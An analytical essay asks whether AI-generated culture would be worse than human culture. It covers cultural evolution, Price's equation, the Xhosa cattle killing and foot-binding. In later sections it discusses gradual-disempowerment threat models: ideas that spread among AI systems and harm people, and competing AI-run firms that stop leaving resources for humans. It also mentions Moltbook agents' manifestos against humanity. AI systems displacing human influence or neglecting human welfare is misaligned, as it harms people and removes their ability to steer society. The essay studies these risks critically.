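# Would a culture generated by AI be worse than human culture?

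## What is being compared, and what "necessarily worse" claims

Culture, in the broadest sense, means the beliefs, practices, values, art and media that people learn from one another and pass on. For nearly all of history, only people made things such as songs and recipes, taught them to others and decided which to keep. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of this work. They write stories, make pictures and music, explain things to students and choose which posts appear on a screen. Some researchers warn that a culture produced mostly by AI would serve people badly. This warning often rests on an implicit comparison between a human culture assumed to be good unless something goes wrong and a machine culture assumed to be bad.

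In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without people, and that they would serve people less well as machines took over human roles, even if no machine ever rebelled. They call a system "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want, and explicitly set aside whether it is ethical or just. In the milder of the two outcomes they describe for culture, AI systems produce most entertainment and teaching material, still for human audiences, and people meet culture through AI intermediaries that select and interpret it. Human artists work in niches or direct the machines. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose arts are in some ways more vibrant than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states.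 They write that this outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself", although it would leave people far less able to steer culture. In the more extreme outcome, culture runs mainly for and between AI systems, and people neither understand it nor benefit from it.

The paper does not claim that AI culture must be worse. It calls the present fit between social systems and human wants "neither automatic nor inherent", which suggests that human culture is not good by nature. Kulveit's later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, says more starkly that a culture that spreads primarily between AI systems "could be arbitrarily bad for humans". That is a possibility, and showing that AI culture is bound to be worse would take further premises. One reader replied under the essay that a culture that doesn't need a group of people has no reason to be hostile to them either, and might be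 merely indifferent.

### Culture and its three processes

The word "culture" is hard to define. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, report that some scholars use it for the sum of collective human experience, while others have judged it incoherent or impossible to measure. The most useful definition for comparing human and machine culture is one that does not settle the question in advance. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) takes such a definition from the study of cultural evolution, where culture is information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from other individuals by social transmission. Bread recipes, prayers, proofs, prejudices and chess openings all count, but something a person works out alone and never shares does not. The definition does not require culture to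 be good, so a culture can be rich in this sense and still be cruel or false.

Culture in this sense changes through variation, transmission and selection. Variation means that a practice, idea or work exists in different versions, called cultural variants. Transmission occurs when one host passes a variant to another, where a host is whoever or whatever holds the variant. Selection occurs when hosts adopt variants at different rates, so that some become common and others rare. Brinkmann and colleagues illustrate all three with European history between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder from China added a new variant to warfare, Gutenberg's press changed transmission, and the Renaissance taste for Classical models changed selection.

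AI systems enter at all three points. They add variants partly by recombining existing ideas. An early image generator, for example, drew a convincing armchair in the shape of an avocado when asked for one. They also add variants through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly learned this way. In the second game, it played a move that it estimated a human player would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. Professional play had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, as measured by a strong Go program, but it improved sharply after the match. Some of the new human moves resembled neither earlier human moves nor AlphaGo's.

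The main new means of transmission are large language models, programs that produce text after training on very large collections of writing. Like a book, a language model stores knowledge, but it can also answer questions about that knowledge, as a teacher would. This may preserve things people would otherwise lose. It may also cause losses, because the models handle poorly the languages and communities for which they have little training text. A writer from such a community who uses one to polish a draft may get back something less distinctive. Machines have influenced selection the longest. Recommender systems rank posts, films and possible friends, mostly to hold attention, and so affect which variants people encounter.

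People also select among machines when they buy one model and drop another, or when paid raters score a model's answers so that further training can favour the ones they liked. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same three-part scheme and describes AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture. The scheme sorts influences without assessing their relative importance, and Brinkmann and colleagues call their own list of likely effects tentative conjectures.

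### Four ways for AI to take part

"AI culture" can mean several arrangements, which differ in who makes the variants and who picks among them.

| Arrangement | Who makes the variants | Who selects | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work made with AI help | People, with machine suggestions | Mostly people | People |
| AI work for human audiences | AI systems, often at a person's request | People and ranking systems | People |
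| Human culture curated by AI | People | Ranking and recommender systems, then people | People |
| AI-to-AI culture | AI systems | AI systems | AI systems, with people perhaps looking on |

Real works can fit more than one row of the table. *Machine Culture* ends with a conclusion that GPT-4, a language model, wrote from its own summary of the article, with very little human editing. The article as a whole is human work with AI help, but its last paragraph alone is AI work for a human audience. Curation also has more influence than the table shows. Although a recommender system writes nothing, people who earn a living from their audience learn to make what it promotes, which changes human works over time. The term "AI-generated culture" fits best where AI systems produce most of the variants, whoever consumes them, so it covers AI work for human audiences and AI-to-AI culture. An argument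 that works against one of these arrangements may fail against another. For example, the objection that people no longer choose does not apply to a novelist who rejects nine out of ten AI suggestions.

The gravest warnings are about AI-to-AI culture, which so far hardly exists in a pure form. The closest example is Moltbook, a discussion site opened in January 2026 where only AI agents (here, programs built on language models that act over many steps with little supervision) are supposed to post. Within weeks the agents appeared to have founded a crustacean-themed religion and issued manifestos against humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The agents' software activates them on a regular cycle of four hours or more, so an agent left alone posts at steady intervals, and a person who tells it to post immediately breaks the rhythm.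 Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8 per cent posted so irregularly as to suggest human prompting. None of the six themes that went viral came from a clearly autonomous agent. Irregular timing is indirect evidence, since a faulty server would also produce it. The method also misses some human influence, because a person can write an agent's instructions and then leave its schedule alone. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed the site for longer, through 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents. They describe a network in which human users set each agent's goals and source material and continue to steer it.

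It is also unclear how much the agents learn from one another, and without learning there is output but no culture in the sense defined above. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that Moltbook agents talked a great deal but influenced one another very little. What an agent wrote seemed to depend on its underlying model or initial instructions, regardless of what other agents said. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found many of the statistical patterns of human online communities there, such as a few posts drawing most of the attention, but these patterns do not show that any agent picked up an idea from another. *AI-Gram* (2026), a study of an image-sharing network where every account is an AI agent, gives better evidence of transmission. It found that visual themes spread widely from agent to agent, even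 though the agents kept their own styles. Together, these studies describe something young and partly run by humans, so they cannot settle what a mature AI-to-AI culture would be like.

All four arrangements also derive from human culture. Language models learn from what people have written, image generators learn from pictures and captions that people made, and human raters then push the results towards what people like. Guilbeault and colleagues compare this machinery to both a mirror and an engine, because it reflects a culture and also drives it when people read its output and respond. AI culture today therefore comes from the human culture it is being compared with, and some of its faults, such as stereotypes about who becomes a nurse, come from there too.

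The known exceptions are narrow. The Go program AlphaGo Zero trained without any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered human strategies and then surpassed them. But people had supplied the rules of Go, which define exactly what counts as success. Nobody has a comparable test for a funeral rite or a novel, so it is doubtful how far the example generalises.

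### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that AI culture is worse by its nature, and not merely at risk of being worse, needs something like the following argument. The argument is a reconstruction, and Kulveit and colleagues do not state it in this form.

1. Human culture is good for humans by default.
2. Something specific makes it so.
3. AI-generated culture lacks that thing.
4. Nothing else could do the same job in its place.
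5. Therefore AI-generated culture is necessarily worse than human culture.

The opening premise has to say "by default" because nobody could defend it without exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that ideologies have driven people to murder, suicide and genocide. A default is a tendency that holds unless a particular cause disrupts it, so one can accept the premise and still think that some human cultures have been dreadful for the people who lived in them.

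The "something specific" could be any of several quite different things. It might be host dependence, meaning that ideas have so far needed living people to persist. It might be the variety that comes from millions of unlike makers, or the fact that a person with a life of their own made the work. The choice matters for the rest of the argument because AI-generated culture may lack one of these and keep another. For example, a machine-written song that spreads because people enjoy singing it still depends on people to persist, even if no person composed it.

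The argument depends most on the claim that there could be no substitute, which is also the claim that the warnings defend least. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* seems to assume that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. The essay argues that AI systems which really did share human aims could do better than people, who are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. The complaint is slightly unfair on culture, given what the paper concedes about the milder outcome. But it is a good objection to the numbered argument, because a single workable substitute is enough to refute the claim that none is possible. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that making each AI system faithful to its designers is not enough, since competition between firms, states and ideas can still take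 society as a whole in a direction nobody wanted. That is a serious reason to doubt that a substitute would arise or last, but it doesn't show that none could.

The argument also has a logical gap, even if all its premises are true. If AI culture lacks what makes human culture good by default, and nothing can replace it, it follows only that AI culture is not good by default. It could still sometimes turn out well. The first premise also allows for bad human cultures, and some of these may be worse than an AI culture that turned out well. Because the argument starts from a tendency, it needs another premise to show that AI culture is worse in every case.

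### Necessarily, by default, on average, at present

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "necessarily". Read strictly, "necessarily worse" means that every possible AI culture is worse than every possible human culture. One credible counterexample would refute that claim, and no number of disappointing AI novels could prove it. "Worse by default" means that AI culture will be worse unless someone acts to prevent it. Most warnings are naturally read this way, including those that end by calling for action, since there would be little point in trying to prevent something inevitable. Defending this claim requires a causal explanation of what happens when nobody acts.

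"Worse on average" is a statistical claim, so anyone making it has to specify whether the average is over works, whole cultures, or the people who live in them. "Worse at present" is the easiest claim to test and the quickest to go out of date, since a finding about the image generators of 2023 may not hold for later ones.

An invented example shows how the readings differ. Suppose that someone could score whole cultures by how good they are for the people in them, and that three human cultures score 2, 5 and 8 while three AI cultures score 3, 4 and 6. The AI cultures are worse on average (about 4.33 against 5) and at their best (6 against 8). Yet all three score higher than the human culture at 2, and the AI culture at 6 also scores higher than the human culture at 5, so the AI culture is better in four of the nine possible pairings. For "necessarily worse" to hold even among these six,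 every AI culture would have to score below 2, the lowest human score.

The other readings also give different answers in the same example. If the culture at 4 is what AI systems produce when nobody intervenes, and the one at 5 is what people produce when nobody intervenes, then AI culture is worse by default, though deliberate effort could still bring about the one at 6. If only the AI culture at 3 exists so far, then AI culture at present is worse than two of the human cultures, but we can't infer from this how later AI cultures would compare. The average also depends on how many people live in each culture. If eight people in ten live in the human culture that scores 2, and one in ten in each of the others, the average person in a human culture gets 2.9, and people spread evenly over the three AI cultures would now have a higher average.

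The example can also represent Kulveit's fear. If the AI culture at 3 were instead at minus 100, the AI average would drop to minus 30. Anyone choosing between the two groups without knowing which culture they would get should then refuse the AI group. This is a strong practical reason for caution, but it doesn't show that AI culture is necessarily worse, because the AI culture at 6 is still better than two of the human ones.

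All these sums depend on the assumption that a whole way of life, including its music, justice and medicine, can be measured on a single scale. That assumption needs its own defence.

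## Why human culture might be good for humans by default

If human culture is good for humans by default, some process must keep customs useful to the people who hold them, even when nobody plans it. Host dependence is the proposed process with the most developed theory. Much of that theory comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), which treated customs and beliefs as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. Kulveit and colleagues base their account of culture on this work.

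### The argument from host dependence

An idea can persist only if people remember it, act on it and pass it on. Even a book has no effect until somebody reads it. This limits which ideas can survive, though people seldom notice the limits because they have never seen an idea that wasn't subject to them. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* gives the example of Black Forest cake. Bakers make many versions, and one may do well because it tastes better, uses local ingredients or looks good in photographs. But no surviving recipe is millions of words long or deadly to the cook.

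Kulveit and colleagues give recipes, crafts, currency and ways of settling disputes as examples of cultural variants that spread because they helped the communities that held them. A village that knows how to store grain, for instance, has more people alive in spring to teach the method to their children. Boyd and Richerson add that people prefer to copy those who are successful or prestigious, and to do what most of their neighbours do. Copying successful people speeds up the spread of good methods, since others can adopt them before those with worse methods die out. It also spreads habits that don't help, because an admirer can't easily tell which of a successful person's habits led to the success.

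Some variants spread without helping anyone who holds them. They may exploit a weakness in human psychology, or people may force them on others. Kulveit and colleagues compare these variants to parasites, and the argument suggests only a limit on how much harm they can do. A variant that badly damages its community weakens it against rivals, and if the community fails, the variant tends to disappear too. This is an example of group selection, in which a variant spreads or declines depending on whether the groups that hold it outlast or outgrow other groups.

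Finally, people can notice what their culture is doing to them and change it by criticising customs, teaching their children differently and campaigning for new laws. Genetic evolution has no equivalent. Host dependence is a separate protection that requires only that people stay alive, whereas this one requires them to understand their situation and have some power over it.

### The arithmetic of group selection

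A harmful variant can lose ground because the groups that hold it do badly, and at the same time gain ground inside every group because people keep copying it. Whether it becomes rarer overall depends on which effect is larger. George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory in London around 1970, derived an equation that separates the two:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

For groups of people, z is the share of a group's members who hold the variant, from 0 to 1. The bar means an average over the whole population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average share from one generation to the next. A group's growth, w, is the number of members it will have in the next generation for each current member, and w̄ is average growth. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages. It is negative when groups with more of the variant grow less. In the last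 term, Δz is the change in the variant's share inside a group, and E takes the average across groups. Multiplying by w gives more weight to changes in groups that grow more, since those changes affect more people.

Suppose two groups of equal size hold a harmful variant at shares (z) of 0.8 and 0.2, so the average share is 0.50. Each group's growth (w) is 1.5 minus its share, which gives 0.7 and 1.3, with an average of 1. The products of w and z are 0.56 and 0.26, which average 0.41, and subtracting 0.50 gives a covariance of −0.09. Copying adds 0.05 to the share inside each group, so the second term is 0.05. The two terms sum to −0.04, so the average share falls to 0.46, even though the variant has become more common in both groups.

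Counting people gives the same answer. If each group starts with 100 people, the first group has 70 in the next generation, 85 per cent of whom hold the variant, and the second has 130, 25 per cent of whom hold it. That makes 92 holders among 200 people. The result is less comforting when the same rules are applied over more generations.

| Generation | First group: size and share | Second group: size and share | Average share |
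|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 at 0.80 | 100 at 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 70 at 0.85 | 130 at 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 46 at 0.90 | 163 at 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 27 at 0.95 | 195 at 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 15 at 1.00 | 224 at 0.40 | 0.44 |

By the fourth generation the worse group has almost gone, so selection has little difference between groups left to act on. Copying continues in the survivors, and the average starts to rise again. Once more than half of the second group hold the variant, that group shrinks too. If nothing else changes, the harm stops only when everyone in both groups is dead. Keeping the variant from spreading would take a steady supply of groups that resist it. The groups would also have to differ enough in how common the variant is. If they had started at 0.55 and 0.45, the covariance would have been only −0.0025, and the average would have risen to about 0.55 in one generation.

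The equation is true of any set of numbers, so it cannot show how strong group selection has been in human history, which researchers dispute. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) used anthropologists' reports of how often groups in New Guinea had died out or broken up to estimate that a beneficial custom would need roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread through group selection. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), argues that the idea adds little to ordinary history, since groups do not copy themselves as genes do and people often deliberately design the customs that make their group successful. Defenders of the idea reply that groups stay distinct because newcomers adopt the local majority's customs, and that groups can also copy prosperous neighbours, which spreads customs faster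 than waiting for unsuccessful groups to die out. If the 1995 estimate is about right, group selection could have shaped how people farm or marry over millennia, but it would be too slow to protect a group from a belief that can ruin it in a year.

### The Xhosa cattle killing

The main example of a self-destroying belief in Kulveit's essay is the Xhosa cattle-killing in southern Africa. In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a teenage girl in the independent part of Xhosaland, began to report messages from spirits. They said that the dead would rise, along with new cattle, if the Xhosa killed their herds, destroyed their corn and stopped planting. According to *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987), about 85 per cent of adult men obeyed over the next thirteen months, killing an estimated 400,000 cattle. Some 40,000 people starved to death, and at least another 40,000 left home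 in search of food. Almost all the land the Xhosa still held then went to white settlers or to black clients of the Cape government.

These figures are estimates. The number of cattle comes from a British official's letter, and the number of deaths from a newspaper and a bishop. Peires says both agree with his own calculations. He derived the 85 per cent from population returns for seven chiefdoms under British rule, counting men who had left by the end of 1857 as believers. South African History Online cautions that most of the surviving sources for this period come from the archives of colonialists and their supporters.

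The prophecy reached people who had already lost much. Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, describes the frontier wars that took large tracts of Xhosa land, the British annexation of about half the country in 1847, and a war from 1850 to 1853 in which imperial troops burned crops and seized cattle. A new governor, Sir George Grey, then set British magistrates over the chiefs. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that had arrived on a ship in 1853, killed as many as 100,000 animals, and some owners lost their whole herd. The Xhosa commonly saw such a plague as punishment for wrongdoing, so killing tainted cattle to make way for clean ones was less strange to them than it sounds now.

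Peires calls the disease a necessary cause, since lungsickness had never reached the one chiefdom that refused entirely to take part. But the disease alone does not explain who believed, because the Mfengu, African allies of the colony, reported losing 90 per cent or more of their cattle, and almost all Mfengu refused to kill the rest. Among the Xhosa, an old ethic of sharing strengthened belief. Believers called themselves *amathamba*, the soft ones, meaning people who put duty before self-interest. They called unbelievers *amagogotya*, a word that also suggests stinginess. Xhosa custom demanded such hospitality that a headman had to pay a penalty if someone died of hunger near his homestead. Because the new herds would supposedly appear only after the last old beast had died, a man who kept his cattle seemed to be denying everyone else their share.

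This is a problem for the second step of the host-dependence argument. A norm that had helped Xhosa communities survive also helped spread a belief that led to their starvation. Variants work in combination, so a useful one can help a disastrous one spread. Feedback also came too slowly. When the dead failed to rise in August 1856, Nongqawuse and her uncle could blame the people who had not killed their cattle, and the movement survived three more failed dates before it collapsed in May 1857.

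The belief vanished, as Kulveit's essay says, but the Xhosa survived. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that they now number more than nine million and are South Africa's second-largest ethnic group. Survivors abandoned the prophecy after all its dates had passed, so the belief ended partly because people learned from its failure, not only because believers died. The case is therefore weaker evidence for group selection than it first appears, and better evidence of how much people can suffer before any limit takes effect.

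### Foot-binding and how it ended

Foot-binding in China lasted about a thousand years. When a girl was about six to eight, her mother or another relative bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and wrapped it tightly, day and night, to produce a foot about four inches long. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) reports complications including gangrene and paralysis, and cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died from it. The first certain record of the practice is an eleventh-century poem in praise of a palace dancer. The fashion spread from the court to the upper classes and then to the rest of society, and by 1835 it affected 50 to 80 per cent of women, depending on the area.

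Host dependence did little to prevent this, because women with bound feet still had children and taught the practice to their daughters. Group selection could also do little in regions where almost every community bound girls' feet. The groups barely differed, so the covariance in Price's equation was close to zero.

Mackie argues that foot-binding persisted because it was a self-enforcing convention, which each family had reason to follow as long as other families did. He traces its origin to rich and powerful men who wanted exclusive sexual access to their many consorts. The practice spread down the social scale as lower-ranking families competed to marry their daughters upwards, and it became a condition of respectable marriage. Even parents who hated it then had little choice, because a family that stopped alone put its daughter's chance of a husband at risk. If every family in a district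 had stopped at once, no daughter would have lost that chance.

On this account, a ban fails unless it also changes what parents expect other parents to do. The Manchu rulers tried to abolish foot-binding in 1665, with frightening penalties, and issued another edict in 1847, but neither attempt worked. Reformers later had more success with a method that missionaries first used among their converts in 1874. Parents joined an association and promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise gave girls with unbound feet a pool of possible husbands. A Chinese society founded in Shanghai in 1897 grew to 300,000 members. Campaigners also argued against foot-binding in terms familiar to Chinese readers and told them how it looked abroad. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet fell from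 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and to zero in 1919.

Later evidence puts part of this account in doubt. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) analyses the marriages of 7,314 rural women, using interviews by Gates, Bossen and Brown. Two-thirds of the women did not marry into a wealthier household, and 22 per cent married into a poorer one. In most regions, women with bound feet were not significantly more likely to marry up than other women, though there was a link in Sichuan. One Hubei woman, whose uncle had bound her feet and who earned much of her family's cash by weaving, still resented at 83 that her relatives had married her to a man with no land. When asked why families bound feet, women most often mentioned tradition, custom or popularity, and only 35.7 per cent mentioned marriage.

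These findings count against the idea that foot-binding helped women marry richer husbands. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it was a convention, which requires only that parents feared what would happen if they alone stopped. Most of the women also married when the custom was breaking down or had already broken down, so unbound girls should have had little trouble finding husbands. If the fear was unfounded even in earlier times, the case for human culture looks worse, because families would have been crippling their daughters for no benefit.

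Ending foot-binding took deliberate reform. Mackie later described villages in Senegal that, without knowing of his article, had reinvented the pledge to stop the genital cutting of girls. So people can correct a harmful culture, and can do it quickly once they find a way to act together. But influential Chinese writers condemned foot-binding throughout the nineteenth century with no apparent effect, which suggests that criticism without coordination achieves little.

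### Customs that only look useless

The anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected many more harmful customs in *Sick Societies* (1992) to argue against his colleagues' habit of assuming that any lasting custom must do some good. One of his cases is the Marind-anim of New Guinea, whose fertility rites required women to have sex with many men. The rites appear to have made many women infertile through infection, and the Marind-anim kept up their numbers by taking children in raids on other peoples. The lost fertility should have made the custom die out, but neighbouring groups bore much of the harm.

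Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, gives good reasons in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) not to assume a strange custom is useless. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon, for example, scrape, grate, wash and rest bitter manioc, a root containing cyanide, over several days before anyone eats it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, so even a clever cook who skipped the other steps would notice nothing wrong. Slow poisoning could take years to cause visible harm, and she might never connect it with her cooking. Henrich concludes that people often do well to follow customs they cannot explain.

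The manioc example is persuasive because the poison and its removal can both be measured. It shows that a custom may have a hidden benefit even if it puzzles outsiders, so their puzzlement is poor evidence against it. Claims about other customs need the same kind of evidence. The most plausible benefit of foot-binding was a better marriage, but researchers who looked for this benefit mostly failed to find it. Henrich's argument is strongest for food, tools and medicine, where a bad method eventually hurts the people who use it. It gives much less support to customs whose main victims, such as young girls, have no say in them.

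### Adaptive does not mean good

A variant is adaptive if it helps something in particular survive or spread, but it is good for people only if it makes their lives better. Adaptive variants often do. Kulveit and colleagues draw a parallel with animals, which need to be reasonably healthy and well fed to breed, even though natural selection is not directed at making them happy. Similarly, a culture that needs many healthy workers and soldiers benefits from feeding them. But Price's equation measures growth and has no term for welfare, and a group can grow by making other people's lives worse.

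Suppose a group of 100 people starts raiding its neighbours for food. It grows to 140, while the neighbours fall from 100 to 40. The share of people living in a raiding culture has risen from 50 to 78 per cent, so raiding is adaptive for the raiders. But there are also 20 fewer people alive, and many of the rest have lost relatives. Conquest has spread languages, religions and laws in this way for much of history. Slavery could spread for a similar reason, since it made owners wealthier while harming the people they enslaved. Mackie quotes a Portuguese report from 1609 of people inland from Mogadishu who sewed up the genitals of young female slaves because it raised their price.

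In the Xhosa case, competition between groups punished the people who had destroyed their own food, but it also rewarded the Cape Colony, which had helped to make them desperate and then gained their land. Kulveit's essay similarly concedes that the worst lasting ideologies tend to direct harm outwards. An ideology that kills its own believers soon has none left, but this limit may not apply to one that kills or exploits outsiders.

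### Hanson's claim that the process has already broken down

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that cultural evolution explains most of human success, but thinks it no longer works for the deepest parts of modern culture. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with Ivan, he distinguishes practices that individuals or firms can easily vary, such as technology, from norms that whole societies share, such as those about marriage, schooling and family size. He says that easily varied practices still improve quickly, but that shared norms can improve only through selection between societies, and that this selection has weakened. He calls the result cultural drift, meaning change in shared norms that is not guided by selection.

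Hanson compares today's cultures with those of 1700. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures then lived close to starvation, and neighbours could soon absorb a community that adopted a damaging marriage custom. Governments later merged these cultures into one or two hundred nations, often by force, as when France imposed a common language in the nineteenth century. Over the past century the world's elites have come to share much the same norms. Wealth, medicine and peace now let badly adapted cultures survive. Before 1700 the world economy took about 1,000 years to double. It now takes less than 20, so cultures have to adapt far faster. Since about 1900 artists, activists and youth movements have also changed norms deliberately, for reasons that he thinks have little to do with survival.

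In terms of Price's equation, Hanson claims that the covariance has shrunk, because there are fewer distinct groups and their growth depends less on their norms, while change inside each group has grown. At the New Guinea estimate of 500 to 1,000 years, group selection could just about keep up with conditions that changed over a millennium, but not with conditions that change every generation.

Falling birth rates are his main sign that something has gone wrong. He expects population and then innovation to decline, and groups with many children, such as the Amish, to eventually replace our civilisation. The Amish number about 400,000 and have doubled roughly every 20 years for over a century. At that rate they would reach about 410 million in 200 years and 6.6 billion in 280, although nobody knows whether a group that large would keep the same way of life.

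The historical comparison is broadly plausible, but the numbers are rough. Ivan objected that religious and conservative people still tend to have more children than others, so some variety and selection remain. Hanson answered that two or even ten kinds of culture are still far fewer than hundreds of thousands. That is fair, but it leaves open how much the old peasant cultures differed in the norms that matter. He also uses analogies. Small, separate habitats such as reefs have produced a large share of living species, and he says that industries with many small firms innovate more than concentrated ones. Neither analogy shows how strongly selection acts on marriage customs. Hanson himself calls harmful net drift plausible, "though not obviously" true, in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post in which he hopes that AI might bring selection back.

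Critics have mostly attacked Hanson's forecast. Ivan's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, agrees that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that a smaller population would stop innovation. It notes that the economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, wrote that his results were not a forecast. It also quotes Boyd and Richerson, who think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics.

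*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, selection would be working as it should. Hanson answers that people who value open inquiry and liberty have reason to fear losing them. That is a sensible reason, but it comes from his values, not from evolutionary theory. Low birth rates raise the same difficulty. They are maladaptive because they threaten a culture's survival, yet many people with one child or none are living as they prefer.

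The decline in selection pressure has also been a great benefit. Group selection removes harmful customs partly through famine, defeat and disease, so fewer communities die when it works badly. If Hanson is right, people now depend more on noticing harm and reforming their customs before selection removes them.

Culture depends on human hosts, which loosely limits how much it can harm them. A cultural variant that destroys all its hosts dies out, but it can first hurt them for centuries or kill tens of thousands, and the limit hardly protects outsiders at all. This dependence gives reason to expect a custom to be good only under narrower conditions. The reason is strongest when the people harmed by a custom decide whether to keep it, and can connect the harm with its cause soon enough to change course. Much everyday knowledge about food, tools and building meets those conditions reasonably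 well. Customs that harm daughters, captives, neighbours or later generations often don't, and their human origin gives little reason to expect them to be good.

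## What changes when AI systems make, spread and select ideas

Every idea has so far needed living people, and this dependence has limited the harm a culture can do. But AI systems can now hold an idea, act on it and pass it to another system. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace people in every role they play in cultural evolution. The printing press copied books faster than scribes could, but people still wrote, chose and read them.

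### Ideas that can persist on machines

Kulveit explains the danger in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* by comparing ideas with diseases. A germ that kills its hosts too quickly has trouble spreading, and he gives Ebola as an example. But this limit protects only the species the germ depends on. A virus that circulates mainly in one species and occasionally infects another can be deadly to the second without slowing its own spread. In the same way, an idea that circulates mainly among AI systems could ruin the people it reached and go on spreading.

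It is less clear which ideas would do well. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that selection might favour ideas that AI systems easily understand and pass on, or ideas that benefit those systems. A reader's comment under Kulveit's essay gives a reason to doubt that the favoured ideas would benefit anyone. Beliefs often take a long time to affect their holders' survival, so the ones that spread are mostly those that people are inclined to repeat. For example, people in China took toxic elixirs of immortality for centuries, while handwashing caught on late. AI culture might likewise fill up with strange material that helps neither people nor machines.

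Kulveit and colleagues also expect culture to change faster. Websites already test versions of their content on readers and keep whatever holds attention best. AI systems could run such tests on arguments, fictional characters and ideologies. This would be dangerous even if people still made every final choice, because faster testing would find more ways to exploit human weaknesses. People would also have less time to develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness of spam email that they learned slowly.

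For now, AI systems depend on people to build chips, run power stations and replace broken parts, so an idea that killed everyone would soon stop the machines too. The argument applies fully only once machines can maintain themselves. Until then, an idea can harm many people, but not everyone, without endangering the machines.

### The two-group example without group selection

In the earlier example, 80% of one group and 20% of another held a harmful variant. Copying raised the share in each group by 5 percentage points, but because the group with more of the variant grew more slowly, the share across both groups combined fell from 50% to 46%.

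Now suppose the holders are AI systems and the variant harms only people. The variant no longer affects its holders' growth, so growth (w) is 1 in both groups and the covariance is zero. Only the copying term in Price's equation is left, and the average share rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

| Generation | Average share when the variant slows its holders' growth | Average share when growth is unrelated to the variant |
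|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

If copying continues at this rate, every system will have the variant after 16 generations. That would take 400 years with human generations of 25 years, enough time for several reform movements, but only 16 months if AI systems completed a round of copying every month.

The same result follows for any culture that loses group selection. If peace, medicine and trade let two human communities grow equally fast whatever they believe, the covariance is again zero and the average again rises to 0.55. Hanson makes this complaint about modern human culture. So losing group selection cannot by itself make AI culture worse than a human culture that has also lost it.

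The two cultures could still differ in how copying works. People who copy a harmful custom usually have to live with it, or watch their relatives do so. Some of them then give it up, which lowers the 0.05 and may make it negative. AI systems that copy a variant harmful only to people get no such feedback unless somebody builds it in.

However, the 0.05 was an assumption. If the systems tended to reject the variant, so that it lost 0.05 in each group, the average would fall to 0.45. Without group selection, the result depends entirely on what the systems are inclined to copy, which their developers can influence considerably through training. The mechanism explains how AI culture could become very harmful, but it doesn't show that it would.

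### Indifference can still be costly

One reader objected that the argument in Kulveit's essay would also prove something false. Most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa brains to spread, so by the same logic world culture should have evolved to be as incompatible as possible with Xhosa survival. Another reader answered that such selection would neither favor nor work against Xhosa survival.

That reply is right about selection, and it counters any suggestion that AI culture would naturally turn against people. But the Xhosa example may not be reassuring, because although they survived, a colonial society whose ideas could spread without the Xhosa took large tracts of their land.

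Indifference does harm when looking after people costs something. Suppose that two groups of AI-run firms compete, and that 80 per cent of firms in one group and 20 per cent in the other follow a norm of leaving land and electricity for people. All the firms in a group share the cost, as they would a tax, so the first group shrinks by 3 per cent each round and the second grows by 3 per cent. The covariance between following the norm and growth is only −0.009 in the first round. Yet after 20 rounds the average share of firms that follow the norm has fallen from 0.50 to 0.34, although the share inside each group has stayed the same and no firm wishes anyone harm. Another comment under the essay makes the similar point that a single dominant AI might keep people around because it liked them, but hard competition might prevent fifty AIs from doing so.

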